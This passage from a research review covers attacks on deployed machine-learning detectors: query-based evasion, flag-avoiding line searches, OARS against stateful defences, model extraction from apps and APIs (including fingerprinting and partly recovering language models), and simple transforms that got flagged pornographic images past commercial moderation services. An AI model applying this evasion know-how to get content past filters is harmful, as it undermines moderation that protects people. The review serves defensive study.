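An attacker can use the target's answers to train a similar model instead of looking for an existing one. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, of which 47 concerned image classifiers. They describe three common measures of a copy's quality. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target, including when the target is wrong. Transferability is how often adversarial inputs that fool the copy also fool the target.

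Copying a model takes fewer queries when it returns scores instead of only labels, because each answer contains more information, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains. The three-input detector was an extreme case, since four scores revealed all its parameters. At the 2019 price of Google's service, an attacker could label 100,000 images for $150 and a million for $1,500. The attacker would also have to collect the images and train the copy.

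Training a copy can take much less compute than training the original. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) reports that an original model took 56 GPU hours to train, while a much smaller copy took about five minutes on one GPU. The copy learned from the numerical representations that the original returned. A malware filter that returns only a verdict would provide far less information per query.

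Recovering the original parameters exactly is more difficult. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, cites a 2024 study in which researchers recovered the final layer of some OpenAI production models for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into scores for possible next tokens. Having it does not let an attacker compute a gradient through the layers before it.

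An attacker may only need to learn which model is deployed. *From Models to Services* also describes LLMmap, a tool that could distinguish 42 language-model versions with over 95% accuracy in eight interactions, even when the models were running under unknown instructions. If an attacker learned that a phishing filter runs an open model, they could download that model's parameters. The filter's rules and any additional training would still be hidden, but the earlier results on pretraining suggest that the public model could be a good surrogate.

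A copy can agree with a detector on most ordinary files and still mispredict which small changes will alter the detector's verdict. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), which builds copies of real antivirus engines from their yes-or-no verdicts, notes that high agreement with an engine, or even successful evasion of the copy, didn't show that earlier copies had learned the engine's exact decision boundary. Transferability measures the danger better because it depends on how many altered files get past the real detector.

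### Models on users' devices

A company that runs its detector inside an app gives everyone who installs the app a copy of the model. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) showed that simple tools could extract models from mobile apps on a large scale, in some cases within an hour. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of later work, describes a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

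Having the model file doesn't immediately let an attacker compute gradients. Phone apps often use TensorFlow Lite, a format for running models that has no backward pass, so early attackers could run these models but not differentiate them. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) presents a tool that automatically converts such models back into a form that supports gradients. It worked for 92.6% of the 244 models tested.

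*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that PGD succeeded against the converted models 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box methods. The gap depends partly on the black-box methods used, since the best score-based attacks on image classifiers do far better than 10%. But it does show that an operator who converts a model for use on phones gets little protection from the missing backward pass.

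The same review reports that advanced techniques for extracting models from a device's memory or through side channels, such as timing, often work in the laboratory but fail on real apps. These techniques matter mainly when the model is encrypted on the device, because an unencrypted file can be copied directly.

Apple's NeuralHash was exposed in this way. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos bound for its iCloud service against a database of known child sexual abuse images. NeuralHash, a neural network, would turn each photo into a short fingerprint for this comparison. A version of it was already in the phone's operating system, and within two weeks a developer had extracted it and converted it to a standard format. Others soon used it to create pairs of unrelated images with the same fingerprint.

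Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, and that its servers would check any matches using a separate, secret fingerprint. This check could have caught many false matches, but would have missed a photo altered so that it no longer matched on the phone, because the servers would have had no match to check. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

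## Whether the defender can limit or notice the queries

An attacker who has extracted a model from an app can run it as often as they like without anyone noticing. An attacker without a copy has to submit every query to the operator's system, and the operator can refuse to answer, keep records of the queries or close the account.

A simple limit on the number of queries does little to stop an attacker. Chen, Carlini and Wagner noted in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that Google's Cloud Vision service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, the Square Attack's median of 31 queries on Inception-v3 would take about a second. An operator could set a much lower limit, but honest customers may need to check thousands of pictures. The defences in this section instead penalise suspicious queries or make the answers less useful to an attacker.

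### The cost of a flagged query

Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter will usually submit many versions that the filter catches. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the detector classifies it as bad, even if it is a harmless picture of a puppy. A flagged upload may lead to a suspended account, while an upload that passes costs almost nothing. They therefore measure the cost of an attack as

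$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of flagged ones, $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much higher extra cost of a flag.

They based the ratio of the two costs on social networks' published rules. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photos in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. If the attacker's main expense is setting up new accounts, they estimate that a flagged query costs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

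To compare existing decision-based attacks, they ran several on a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier and counted a query as flagged if the picture kept its original label. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median perturbation of 8/255 per pixel value, or a straight-line length of 10. OPT and Sign-OPT estimate how the distance to the decision boundary changes with direction.

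| Measure of the perturbation | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest change to a pixel value | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |
| | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| Straight-line length | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |

With seven flags per account, RayS would use up 35 accounts and HopSkipJump 256 under the same measure. Query totals can also be misleading, because the Boundary Attack makes less than half as many queries as OPT but over three-quarters as many flagged ones.

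Score-based attacks usually start from the flagged original, so nearly every query is flagged until the attack succeeds. The Square Attack's median of 31 queries would therefore include about 30 flags. That is still far fewer than the 244 for RayS, although the two tests used different models and budgets.

### Trading flagged queries for harmless ones

Decision-based attackers can often avoid flags by approaching the boundary from the passing side. The earlier binary search located the boundary of the three-input detector in five queries, three of which were flagged. An attacker could instead start at the passing input and move towards the malicious one in steps of 1/32 of the distance. The first nine inputs pass and the detector flags the tenth. This locates the boundary just as precisely with only one flag.

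The attacker can also take steps of 1/8 until the first flag, return to the last input that passed, and continue in steps of 1/32. In this example, that takes five queries and raises two flags, which is better than the binary search.

Debenedetti and colleagues compare finding the boundary while triggering few flags to a puzzle in which someone drops eggs from a building to find the highest safe floor while breaking as few as possible. To find the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance, a binary search takes about ten queries, around half of them flagged. A full line search takes up to 1,000 queries, with one flagged, and a two-stage line search takes up to about 63, with two flagged.

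This reduces flags only when the attacker is measuring a distance. HopSkipJump uses over 90% of its queries to check which side of the boundary random nearby points fall on, and about half of those points are on the flagged side whatever the attacker does. RayS uses 64% of its queries to measure distances. It can also stop a measurement once a new direction is known to be at least 10% better than the old one, often before causing any flag.

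On ImageNet, full line searches with early stopping reduced RayS's flagged queries from 244 to about 103, but multiplied the number of passing queries by 3.4. The two-stage version had about 138 flagged queries and 8% fewer passing queries than the original RayS, so it is better for the attacker however much worse a flagged query is than a passing one.

The stealthier HopSkipJump is harder to justify. Under the straight-line measure, it reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.56 but needed over 1,400 times as many passing ones. By the table's figures, it makes about 1.1 million extra queries to avoid about 340 flags, so it saves money only if a flag costs over 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query. That ratio is within the estimated range, but an account that uploads a million nearly identical pictures might attract attention even if every one passes.

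### Looking for runs of similar queries

A stateful detector remembers earlier queries and looks for such runs. Chen and colleagues (not the Chen of ZOO) proposed one in 2019 that works as follows:

1. Store each account's queries for a limited time, or up to a limited number.
2. Use a neural network to turn each new picture into a list of 256 numbers. The network has learned to give similar lists to a picture and to rotated, shifted or brightened copies of it.
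3. Find the 50 stored queries from the same account whose lists are closest to the new one, and average their distances from it.
4. If the average is below a threshold, close the account and clear its history.

The detection threshold was set so that 0.1% of ordinary training images, submitted in random order, would trigger it. In tests on CIFAR-10 where the attacker could see only labels, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. The label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections.

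Both attacks triggered one detection every 51 queries, the minimum possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. In effect, the defence allows an attacker 51 queries per account. This seriously hinders an attack that takes thousands of queries, but an attack that succeeds within 50 never triggers detection.

Chen and colleagues also tried to get around their own defence by disguising each query, a technique they call query blinding. For example, the attacker brightens or rotates each picture before submitting it and assumes that the model would have given the same answer for the original. The best disguise came from a neural network trained to change a picture a lot without changing its label. With this disguise, NES succeeded on 76% of images and triggered an average of 97 detections. If the operator stored queries for 100 hours, an attacker with a single account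 who waited for the history to expire after each detection would need over a year.

The defence depends on new accounts being expensive. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers could create as many as they liked, so they compared each query with those from all users. Comparing lists of numbers would be too slow on that scale, so Blacklight uses fingerprints:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely so that tiny changes disappear.
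2. Arrange the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for larger images).
3. Compute a cryptographic hash of each run, with a secret random value mixed in, and keep the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if more than 25 of these hashes match those of any stored fingerprint.

Because Blacklight hashes each run separately, a small change affects only the runs that contain it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 runs, and changing one value alters at most 20 of them, so most of the fingerprint usually stays the same. The secret value prevents attackers from predicting which runs will be in the fingerprint.

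Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, usually within seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. An attacker could pause after each rejection until the operator cleared the stored fingerprints, but if the operator cleared them once a day, even the fastest attack would take about three years.

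In the same tests, the 2019 detector caught less than 2% of queries, and attackers who kept switching accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The detection rate is this low because the detector clears its history after each detection, so it can catch at most one query in 51, or just under 2%.

### Learning from the rejections

Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against attackers who added noise to each query, rotated or shifted it, or took larger steps. Every attack that succeeded triggered at least one detection. But these attackers chose their changes in advance and did not use Blacklight's rejections to adjust them.

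*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes OARS, an attack that uses the defender's rejections to find out how far apart its queries need to be. A rejection shows the attacker that a query was too similar to an earlier one.

To adapt NES, for example, the attacker submits a batch of copies with random noise added. If too many are rejected, the attacker adds more noise to the next batch, and otherwise adds less. This binary search soon finds the smallest amount of noise that usually gets an answer. The attacker then estimates the gradient with that amount, replacing any rejected copy with a new random one, and sets the step size in the same way.

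The table shows results against Blacklight on ImageNet at a budget of 0.05, with 100 images per attack. The ordinary versions of the attacks never succeeded. SurFree is a decision-based attack that tries new directions without estimating a gradient.

| Attack | Feedback | Success with OARS | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NES, targeted | scores | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | scores | 84% | 173 |
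| SurFree | verdicts | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | verdicts | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack | verdicts | 38% | 4,262 |

The attacks' queries had to resemble one another, but much less closely than their designers had made them. Blacklight made some attacks use more queries. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 1,500 instead of 900. The largest increase, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, would cost the attacker about $18 at ordinary cloud prices.

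Feng and colleagues also attacked a stateful malware detector that represents a program's bytes as a grid of numbers. The Square Attack's success rate rose from 57% to 100%, using an average of 615 queries. The budget limited changes to the grid, but staying within it does not guarantee that the altered program still runs.

Attackers could beat the 2019 detector without OARS. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded 98% of the time, using an average of 67 queries and two accounts. About 50 of those queries were used to find out how the detector worked. HopSkipJump needed 21 accounts.

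Making Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold increased the share of ordinary pictures it rejected from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with another stateful defence left the Square Attack with a 95% success rate. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection rates and relates them to the false-alarm rate.

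In the tests against Blacklight, each rejection used up only one of the attacker's queries. An operator could also close accounts after repeated rejections, but would have to allow for false alarms. If each ordinary picture has a 0.2% chance of rejection, an honest customer who submits 1,000 pictures has about an 86% chance of being rejected at least once.

Stateful detection may work better alongside penalties for flagged content. A line search avoids flags by submitting a long run of nearly identical pictures, which is the pattern a stateful detector is designed to catch. Spacing the pictures further apart would reduce rejections but locate the boundary less precisely. Debenedetti and colleagues did not account for stateful detection when they measured the difficulty of their stealthy attacks, so those attacks could be considerably harder to carry out against a filter that uses both.

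### Distorting the scores

An operator can also answer every query but alter the scores. Score-based attacks try to reduce the margin, which is the original top label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, until it falls below zero. If the reported margin rises when the true margin falls, the attacker will discard useful changes to the input.

A 2022 defence called AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) does this without changing the predicted label. Its simplest version divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each. For example, it reports a true margin of 10 as 8 and a true margin of 7 as 11. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for changes that raise the reported margin.

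Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, a paper from February 2026, propose a defence against attackers who search in either direction. It also uses intervals, but splits each into narrow bands that alternate between two rules. For a true margin $L$ in an interval that starts at $b$ and has length $\tau$, the two possible reported margins are

$$L_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b), \qquad L_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h(L-b)$$

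When the true margin falls, the reported margin falls under the first rule and rises under the second. With the paper's settings of $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, an attacker who lowers the true margin from 9.2 to 8.8 sees the reported margin drop from about 10.0 to 7.0. Further progress then looks like a mistake, because true margins of 8.0 and 7.9 are reported as 9.2 and 7.2, both above 7.0. The attacker gets stuck at 8.8 unless a single change lowers the true margin enough to reach the next interval.

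For a version that chooses between the rules at random, they prove a bound on the success of an ordinary attacker, one who accepts only changes that appear to help. If the image starts with a true margin of at least $\tau$, no step changes the margin by more than $\epsilon$, and the first rule applies with probability $p$, the attacker succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor}$$

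For $\tau = 6$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the bound is about 3%, even with unlimited queries. It doesn't cover an attacker who sometimes accepts apparent setbacks.

Fu and colleagues therefore also tested the defence against several versions of the Square Attack, with 2,500 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05. The table gives the accuracy of one of their three classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures under these attacks.

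| How the attacker chooses changes | No defence | AAA, simplest version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepts only apparent improvements | 3.1% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Reverses direction when progress stops | 6.9% | 17.5% | 77.7% |
| Sometimes accepts a setback, at a fixed rate | 32.4% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Accepts setbacks often at first, then less often | 61.5% | 68.5% | 66.3% |

The new defence's worst result is 66.3% accuracy, far better than AAA's 17.5%. But the attack that produced it was weak, leaving 61.5% accuracy even on an undefended model. Most of the remaining accuracy may therefore come from the attacker's poor search method rather than the defence. The results show that the defence resists reversal, but not how well it would work against an attacker who handled setbacks better.

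The gradient-confusion defence mentioned earlier, from October 2026, computes a separate distortion for each input. It uses the model's internals to calculate how the scores respond to changes in the input, then searches for nearby scores that keep the same top label but would point an attacker in a misleading direction.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports that its defense greatly reduced the success of attacks using up to 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.38% to 30.71% at a perturbation budget of 0.05. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, it fell from 97.90% to 33.83%, although another defense, AAA, lowered it further to 26.74%.

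The paper also tests two adaptive versions of the Square Attack on the same ImageNet model. They succeeded 24.04% and 30.12% of the time, less often than the ordinary attack. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so these tests didn't find the worst case. One of them used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over a defence's randomness, but this defence has none.

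The misleading direction is also fairly close to the true one. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction implied by the scores differed from the true one by an average of 25 to 28 degrees during the attack. At 27 degrees, an attacker testing very small random steps would misjudge about 15% of them. Larger steps can behave differently, but *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* itself describes the effect as an increase in the number of queries an attack needs.

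Both 2026 defences leave the model and its decision boundary unchanged, so every adversarial input that worked before still works. Fu and colleagues state that their defence neither helps nor hurts against label-only attacks. An attacker can ignore the scores and use a label-only attack such as RayS, or transfer an input from a surrogate model without querying the target.

Distorting the scores still has some value, because attackers who have to rely on verdicts alone tend to need more queries and trigger more flags. But an operator whose customers need only a verdict can get this benefit by not returning scores. The distortion also affects honest customers. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the gradient-confusion defence changed the reported probabilities by a total of 0.58 per picture on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points from some labels to others. The top label stays the same,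 but a customer who blocks pictures only above a score of 0.8 could end up blocking different ones.

### Attacks on commercial services

Most of these results come from models on researchers' own machines. Wu and colleagues found attacks less effective against commercial cloud services, and other studies show how a laboratory test can make an attack look easier than it is.

One problem for the attacker is that the image format rounds away changes smaller than 1/255. RayS keeps a new direction only if it reduces the largest change to any pixel value. On a real image, that reduction has to be at least 1/255, so the attacker can't detect smaller improvements. Debenedetti and colleagues had to change RayS for this reason when they attacked a commercial detector of sexual images.

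The test used 200 pictures, whereas the few earlier tests of decision-based attacks on commercial systems had used three to five. The original RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median perturbation of 32/255, and 172 of them were flagged. The stealthier version needed 311 queries to reach the same median, and 79 were flagged. The number of queries was therefore not the main obstacle. A few hundred were enough, but the changes to the pictures were visible and four times as large as those in the ImageNet test. The image format may not account for all of that difference, because the detector may also have been harder to fool than the ImageNet model.

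Compression can also undo an attack after it has succeeded. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of cats by up to 0.1 per pixel value so that a classifier labelled them as dogs. They then JPEG-compressed the pictures and measured how much of the classifier's confidence in "dog" remained. They also tested how easily a program could distinguish the altered pictures from the originals by their frequency patterns. Their own score-based attack, ECLIPSE, blurs its gradient estimate and uses a surrogate model to choose where to change the picture.

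| Attack | Pictures that lost less than 0.05 confidence | Pictures that lost less than 0.3 confidence | Detection by frequency pattern (AUC) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SimBA, single pixels | 2.00% | 4.00% | 0.63 |
| SimBA, low frequencies | 1.33% | 4.67% | 0.73 |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 26.67% | 0.96 |
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 89.33% | 0.50 |

These figures are most relevant to an attacker who perfects a picture on one system and then uploads it to another that compresses it. If the target compresses every query before classifying it, the attacker's feedback already reflects the compression, and changes that compression removes won't appear to help. ECLIPSE also stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so a small drop in that score can restore the right label. An attacker could continue until the score was higher, but this would take more queries.

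An attack that uses fewer queries can also produce a more conspicuous picture. The Square Attack was among the fastest of the four, but its pictures were by far the easiest to detect automatically. Panebianco and colleagues also asked 127 people to judge how altered the pictures looked. Pictures from the low-frequency version of SimBA looked less altered to them than those from the Square Attack or single-pixel SimBA. An operator who never notices the queries may therefore still catch the finished picture, particularly if a human moderator looks at it.

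## What attackers of deployed detectors have been seen to do

Researchers can show what an attacker could do to a commercial detector, but evidence of what spammers, phishers and malware writers actually do is scarce because companies seldom publish the attacks they see. Most of that evidence suggests that they use simple tricks that need no gradient and often no queries. At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly made a remark that Apruzzese and colleagues record as "Real attackers guess".

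Two years earlier, the consulting firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for such attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. An attack reaches the database only if somebody notices and reports it, so these counts are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. The researchers therefore asked a security company for records from a working detector.

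### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The company's detector examines a screenshot of each web page using several image classifiers, for tasks such as identifying logos and finding login forms. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends the uncertain ones to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174 of those imitating the 40 most commonly targeted sites.

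Two of the researchers independently reviewed these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after viewing 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 had confused the detector because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for example after a company changed its logo. The table shows what the makers of the 100 candidates had done.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---:|
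| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading the impersonated company's name, which phishers have done for decades. None of the tricks requires knowledge of the detector. Outsiders could also learn little about it, because to see a verdict, an attacker had to subscribe to the detector maker's product, visit their own phishing page and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist.

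The sample leaves out every page that the detector confidently allowed. An attacker who pushes the score as low as possible, as Biggio and colleagues assume attackers do, would produce such pages, which the analysts would never receive. The 100 pages therefore show what phishers who only partly evaded the detector did at one company in one month.

### Why a gradient attack might go unseen

Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't rule out that some of the 100 pages came from a gradient attack. A finished page contains no record of how its maker designed it. Someone who tries ten blurred logos and keeps the best may end up with much the same page as someone who computes the best blur. They write that the only way to be sure would be to ask the attacker, but they hope investigators will eventually be able to tell the difference using digital forensics.

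Gmail's file-type router has the same problem. The operator would see only the finished file, whether the attacker chose the altered bytes with a gradient or by the random search that Nasr and colleagues describe.

The search for adversarial pages also relied on people looking at them, and people can easily miss a change of 8/255 per pixel. They might still have been suspicious of an ordinary-looking page that confused the detector for no visible reason. An attacker who prepares a page on a surrogate model or an extracted copy leaves only one upload in the operator's records.

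The phishing study is therefore better evidence that phishers have little need of gradients than that none of them use any.

### Facebook's layers of defence

Facebook's defence against spam shows why an attack that works on a single model may fail on a platform. David Freeman of Meta is one of the researchers who wrote "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", and the paper describes four layers that a spammer has to get past:

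1. Automation: is a script or bot performing the action?
2. Access: did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave like a spammer, for example by acting unusually fast?
4. Application: does the post contain banned content, such as nudity or hate speech?

Most research on evasion concerns models like those in the fourth layer, which Facebook treats as the last line of defence. The first layer may stop an attacker who submits hundreds of versions of a picture in quick succession.

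An attacker who gets through the first layer still receives poor feedback. Facebook doesn't reveal which layer blocked a post. It may remove the post, ban the user, show a bot test or wait before acting, and the same post can get different responses at different times. If one layer rates an account as only slightly suspicious, another layer may allow that account fewer actions.

Unreliable feedback is a serious problem for decision-based attacks. If the other layers blocked one post in five regardless of the picture, a binary search that depends on five passing verdicts would get all five right only about a third of the time, and the attacker would not know which searches had gone wrong.

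The paper gives no figures for how many attacks each layer stops or misses, so its description supports only a limited conclusion. The first three layers mainly target bulk abuse and would do little to stop someone with a genuine account who posts a single picture prepared in advance on surrogate models.

### A contest with unlimited queries

In 2021, people from the security industry organised a contest that gave attackers much better feedback. Contestants had 42 days to alter the HTML of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same in a browser but evaded seven detectors. The detectors returned a phishing probability for any page submitted, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Contestants could submit as many pages as they liked, but a tie went to the team with the fewest queries.

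Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team was two scientists from the security company Kaspersky. The third-placed team was one person. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and web pages. The fourth team probably automated much of its search.

The ranking changes if time matters more than queries. The third-place contestant was the first to reach a perfect score, on day 12, while the winners finished on the last day. The winners had planned to copy the detectors by querying them, but dropped the idea when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred queries. They then waited to see how others did, so they did not spend all 42 days working on the attack.

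At the 2019 price of Google's Cloud Vision service, 9,982 queries would cost about $15 and 320 about 48 cents. The winners therefore spent weeks of expert work saving queries, which are worth very little outside the contest unless they get the attacker flagged. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 academic papers and found only three that gave a cost in money and none that counted human effort.

The contestants were security enthusiasts and professionals, not criminals. They saw exact scores and faced no penalty for a flagged page. The contest shows what experts can achieve with forward passes alone, but it is much weaker evidence of how often criminals have that expertise or that kind of access.

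### How much access companies give

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* draws its evidence from a few well-known organisations. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues instead surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, asking each about one of their own projects. The survey ran between April and July 2023. About half of the respondents had models in production, and one in seven worked at a cybersecurity company.

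In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 7.7% of respondents said that outsiders could access the model itself, while 75.5% said they could not. Outsiders could submit queries to 39.5% of the systems. By combining the answers, Grosse and colleagues estimated that 4.1% of the systems met the usual conditions for white-box evasion and 34.6% met those for black-box evasion. A defender who knows nothing else about a system therefore has much more reason to expect an attacker who can submit queries than one who has the model's parameters.

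The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could submit. The last column shows how many of the 11 black-box evasion papers had attacks that needed that many queries.

| Queries allowed | Respondents | Papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
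| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks fall in a range that companies chose less often than any other except the highest. An attack that takes 1,000 queries would be possible on about 24% of the systems. One that takes only a few dozen, as the Square Attack often does on undefended image classifiers, could be possible on up to 44%.

Keeping the model private may also protect it less than the 7.7% figure suggests. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model, and an attacker who guesses which public model they started from may have a good surrogate.

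Practitioners reported these figures themselves, and their answers were not always consistent. For example, 48.1% said that outsiders could not query the model, but only 36.5% put the number of possible queries at zero. Respondents may also not know every route into their systems. Most of them worked in Europe or North America, and many of their systems were probably not detectors. The survey measured opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, although Grosse and colleagues mention that practitioners in an earlier study had reported cases of evasion.

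### Simple changes to banned pictures

In July 2026, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues tested whether seven simple changes could get a picture past commercial filtering services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google (*Old Tricks, New Models*, 2026). The changes were turning the picture into a negative, converting it to greyscale, swapping its colour channels, and applying two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise. They used no gradients or surrogate models, and they did not optimise the changes against the services.

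Before any changes, OpenAI's service flagged 912 of 1,000 pornographic pictures, Amazon's flagged 962 and Google's flagged 985. The table shows the share of flagged pictures that passed after each change.

| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
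| Random black and white specks | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

Alecci and colleagues limited the density of the specks using a measure of structural similarity on which an unchanged picture scores 1. The table gives results for the densest specks tested that kept the score at 0.6 or above. Without such a limit, some strength of speckling got 99.56% of the pictures past OpenAI's service, but strong enough noise makes any picture unrecognisable.

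Success rates like these matter most to someone with many pictures to post. Inverting the colours would produce about 15 flagged uploads for every picture that got past Google's service, which would use up two accounts at seven flags each. It would produce little more than one flagged upload for every picture that got past Amazon's. A human moderator would notice a negative, but anyone who receives the picture can invert it again and recover the original exactly.

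A wider test of OpenAI's service included 704 flagged pictures of sex, violence and self-harm. Inverting the colours got 34.66% of them past the service, and pictures of self-harm were generally the easiest to get through. The same change worked on 21.47% of flagged pictures from a collection of hateful memes. The meme result is weak evidence about hate speech, because the service checks for hate only in text and must have flagged those pictures for some other reason.

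The study took about 600,000 queries, most to OpenAI's service because it is free. An attacker could therefore practise on OpenAI's service before uploading to a platform that uses it. The number of pictures that would then appear on the platform depends on its other checks and its threshold. For Google's service, Alecci and colleagues counted a picture as unsafe only if the service rated a harmful category as "likely" or "very likely", so a platform with a stricter threshold would catch more.

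Debenedetti and colleagues' optimised attack on a commercial detector of sexual images took a few hundred queries per picture. Simple changes to a picture succeed less often, but they need no queries before the real upload. Keeping the model secret or limiting queries does nothing to stop them.

### Network intrusion detectors

Network intrusion detectors look for signs of attack in traffic, and several researchers consider gradient attacks on them impractical. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* points out that outsiders don't have the deployed model, that operators don't design these systems to answer outside queries, and that the values a detector examines are closely linked.

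Suppose a detector uses the number of packets in a connection, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. A connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average of 500 bytes per packet. A signed gradient step that treats the three features as independent might change them to 11 packets, 4,900 bytes and an average of 520. No real connection can have those values, because 4,900 divided by 11 is about 445.

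*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) similarly criticizes some earlier research for studying only attacks on these calculated values, not on the traffic itself, and some for ignoring that deployed models change over time. A perturbation may stop working after the model is updated, but the transfer attacks on retrained versions of Gmail's router showed that this protection is limited.

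The argument is stronger against gradient attacks than against evasion in general, because attackers can still change their traffic without feedback from the detector. Some of these blind attacks are sophisticated. Apruzzese and colleagues praise one, in which the attacker alters live traffic without knowing which packets will follow, as a realistic treatment of a system that gives no feedback.

### AI agents and the cost of labour

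The view that defenders should base their plans on the attacker's costs depends heavily on the price of skilled work. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos had called engineering a tool for varied attacks the expensive part, but AI agents can write and test code with little supervision and could make that work much cheaper.

Adding labour to the cost formula of Debenedetti and colleagues makes the effect easier to see. If an attacker spends $t$ hours at an hourly wage of $w$ and can use the results on $N$ inputs, the cost per input is

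$$C = \frac{w\,t}{N} + Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where the two query counts are also per input. Suppose the contestant in third place worked two hours a day for 12 days at $50 an hour. The labour would come to $1,200, or $120 for each of the ten pages, while the 61 queries per page would cost 9 cents. If an agent could do the same work for $20 of computing, labour would fall to $2 per page.

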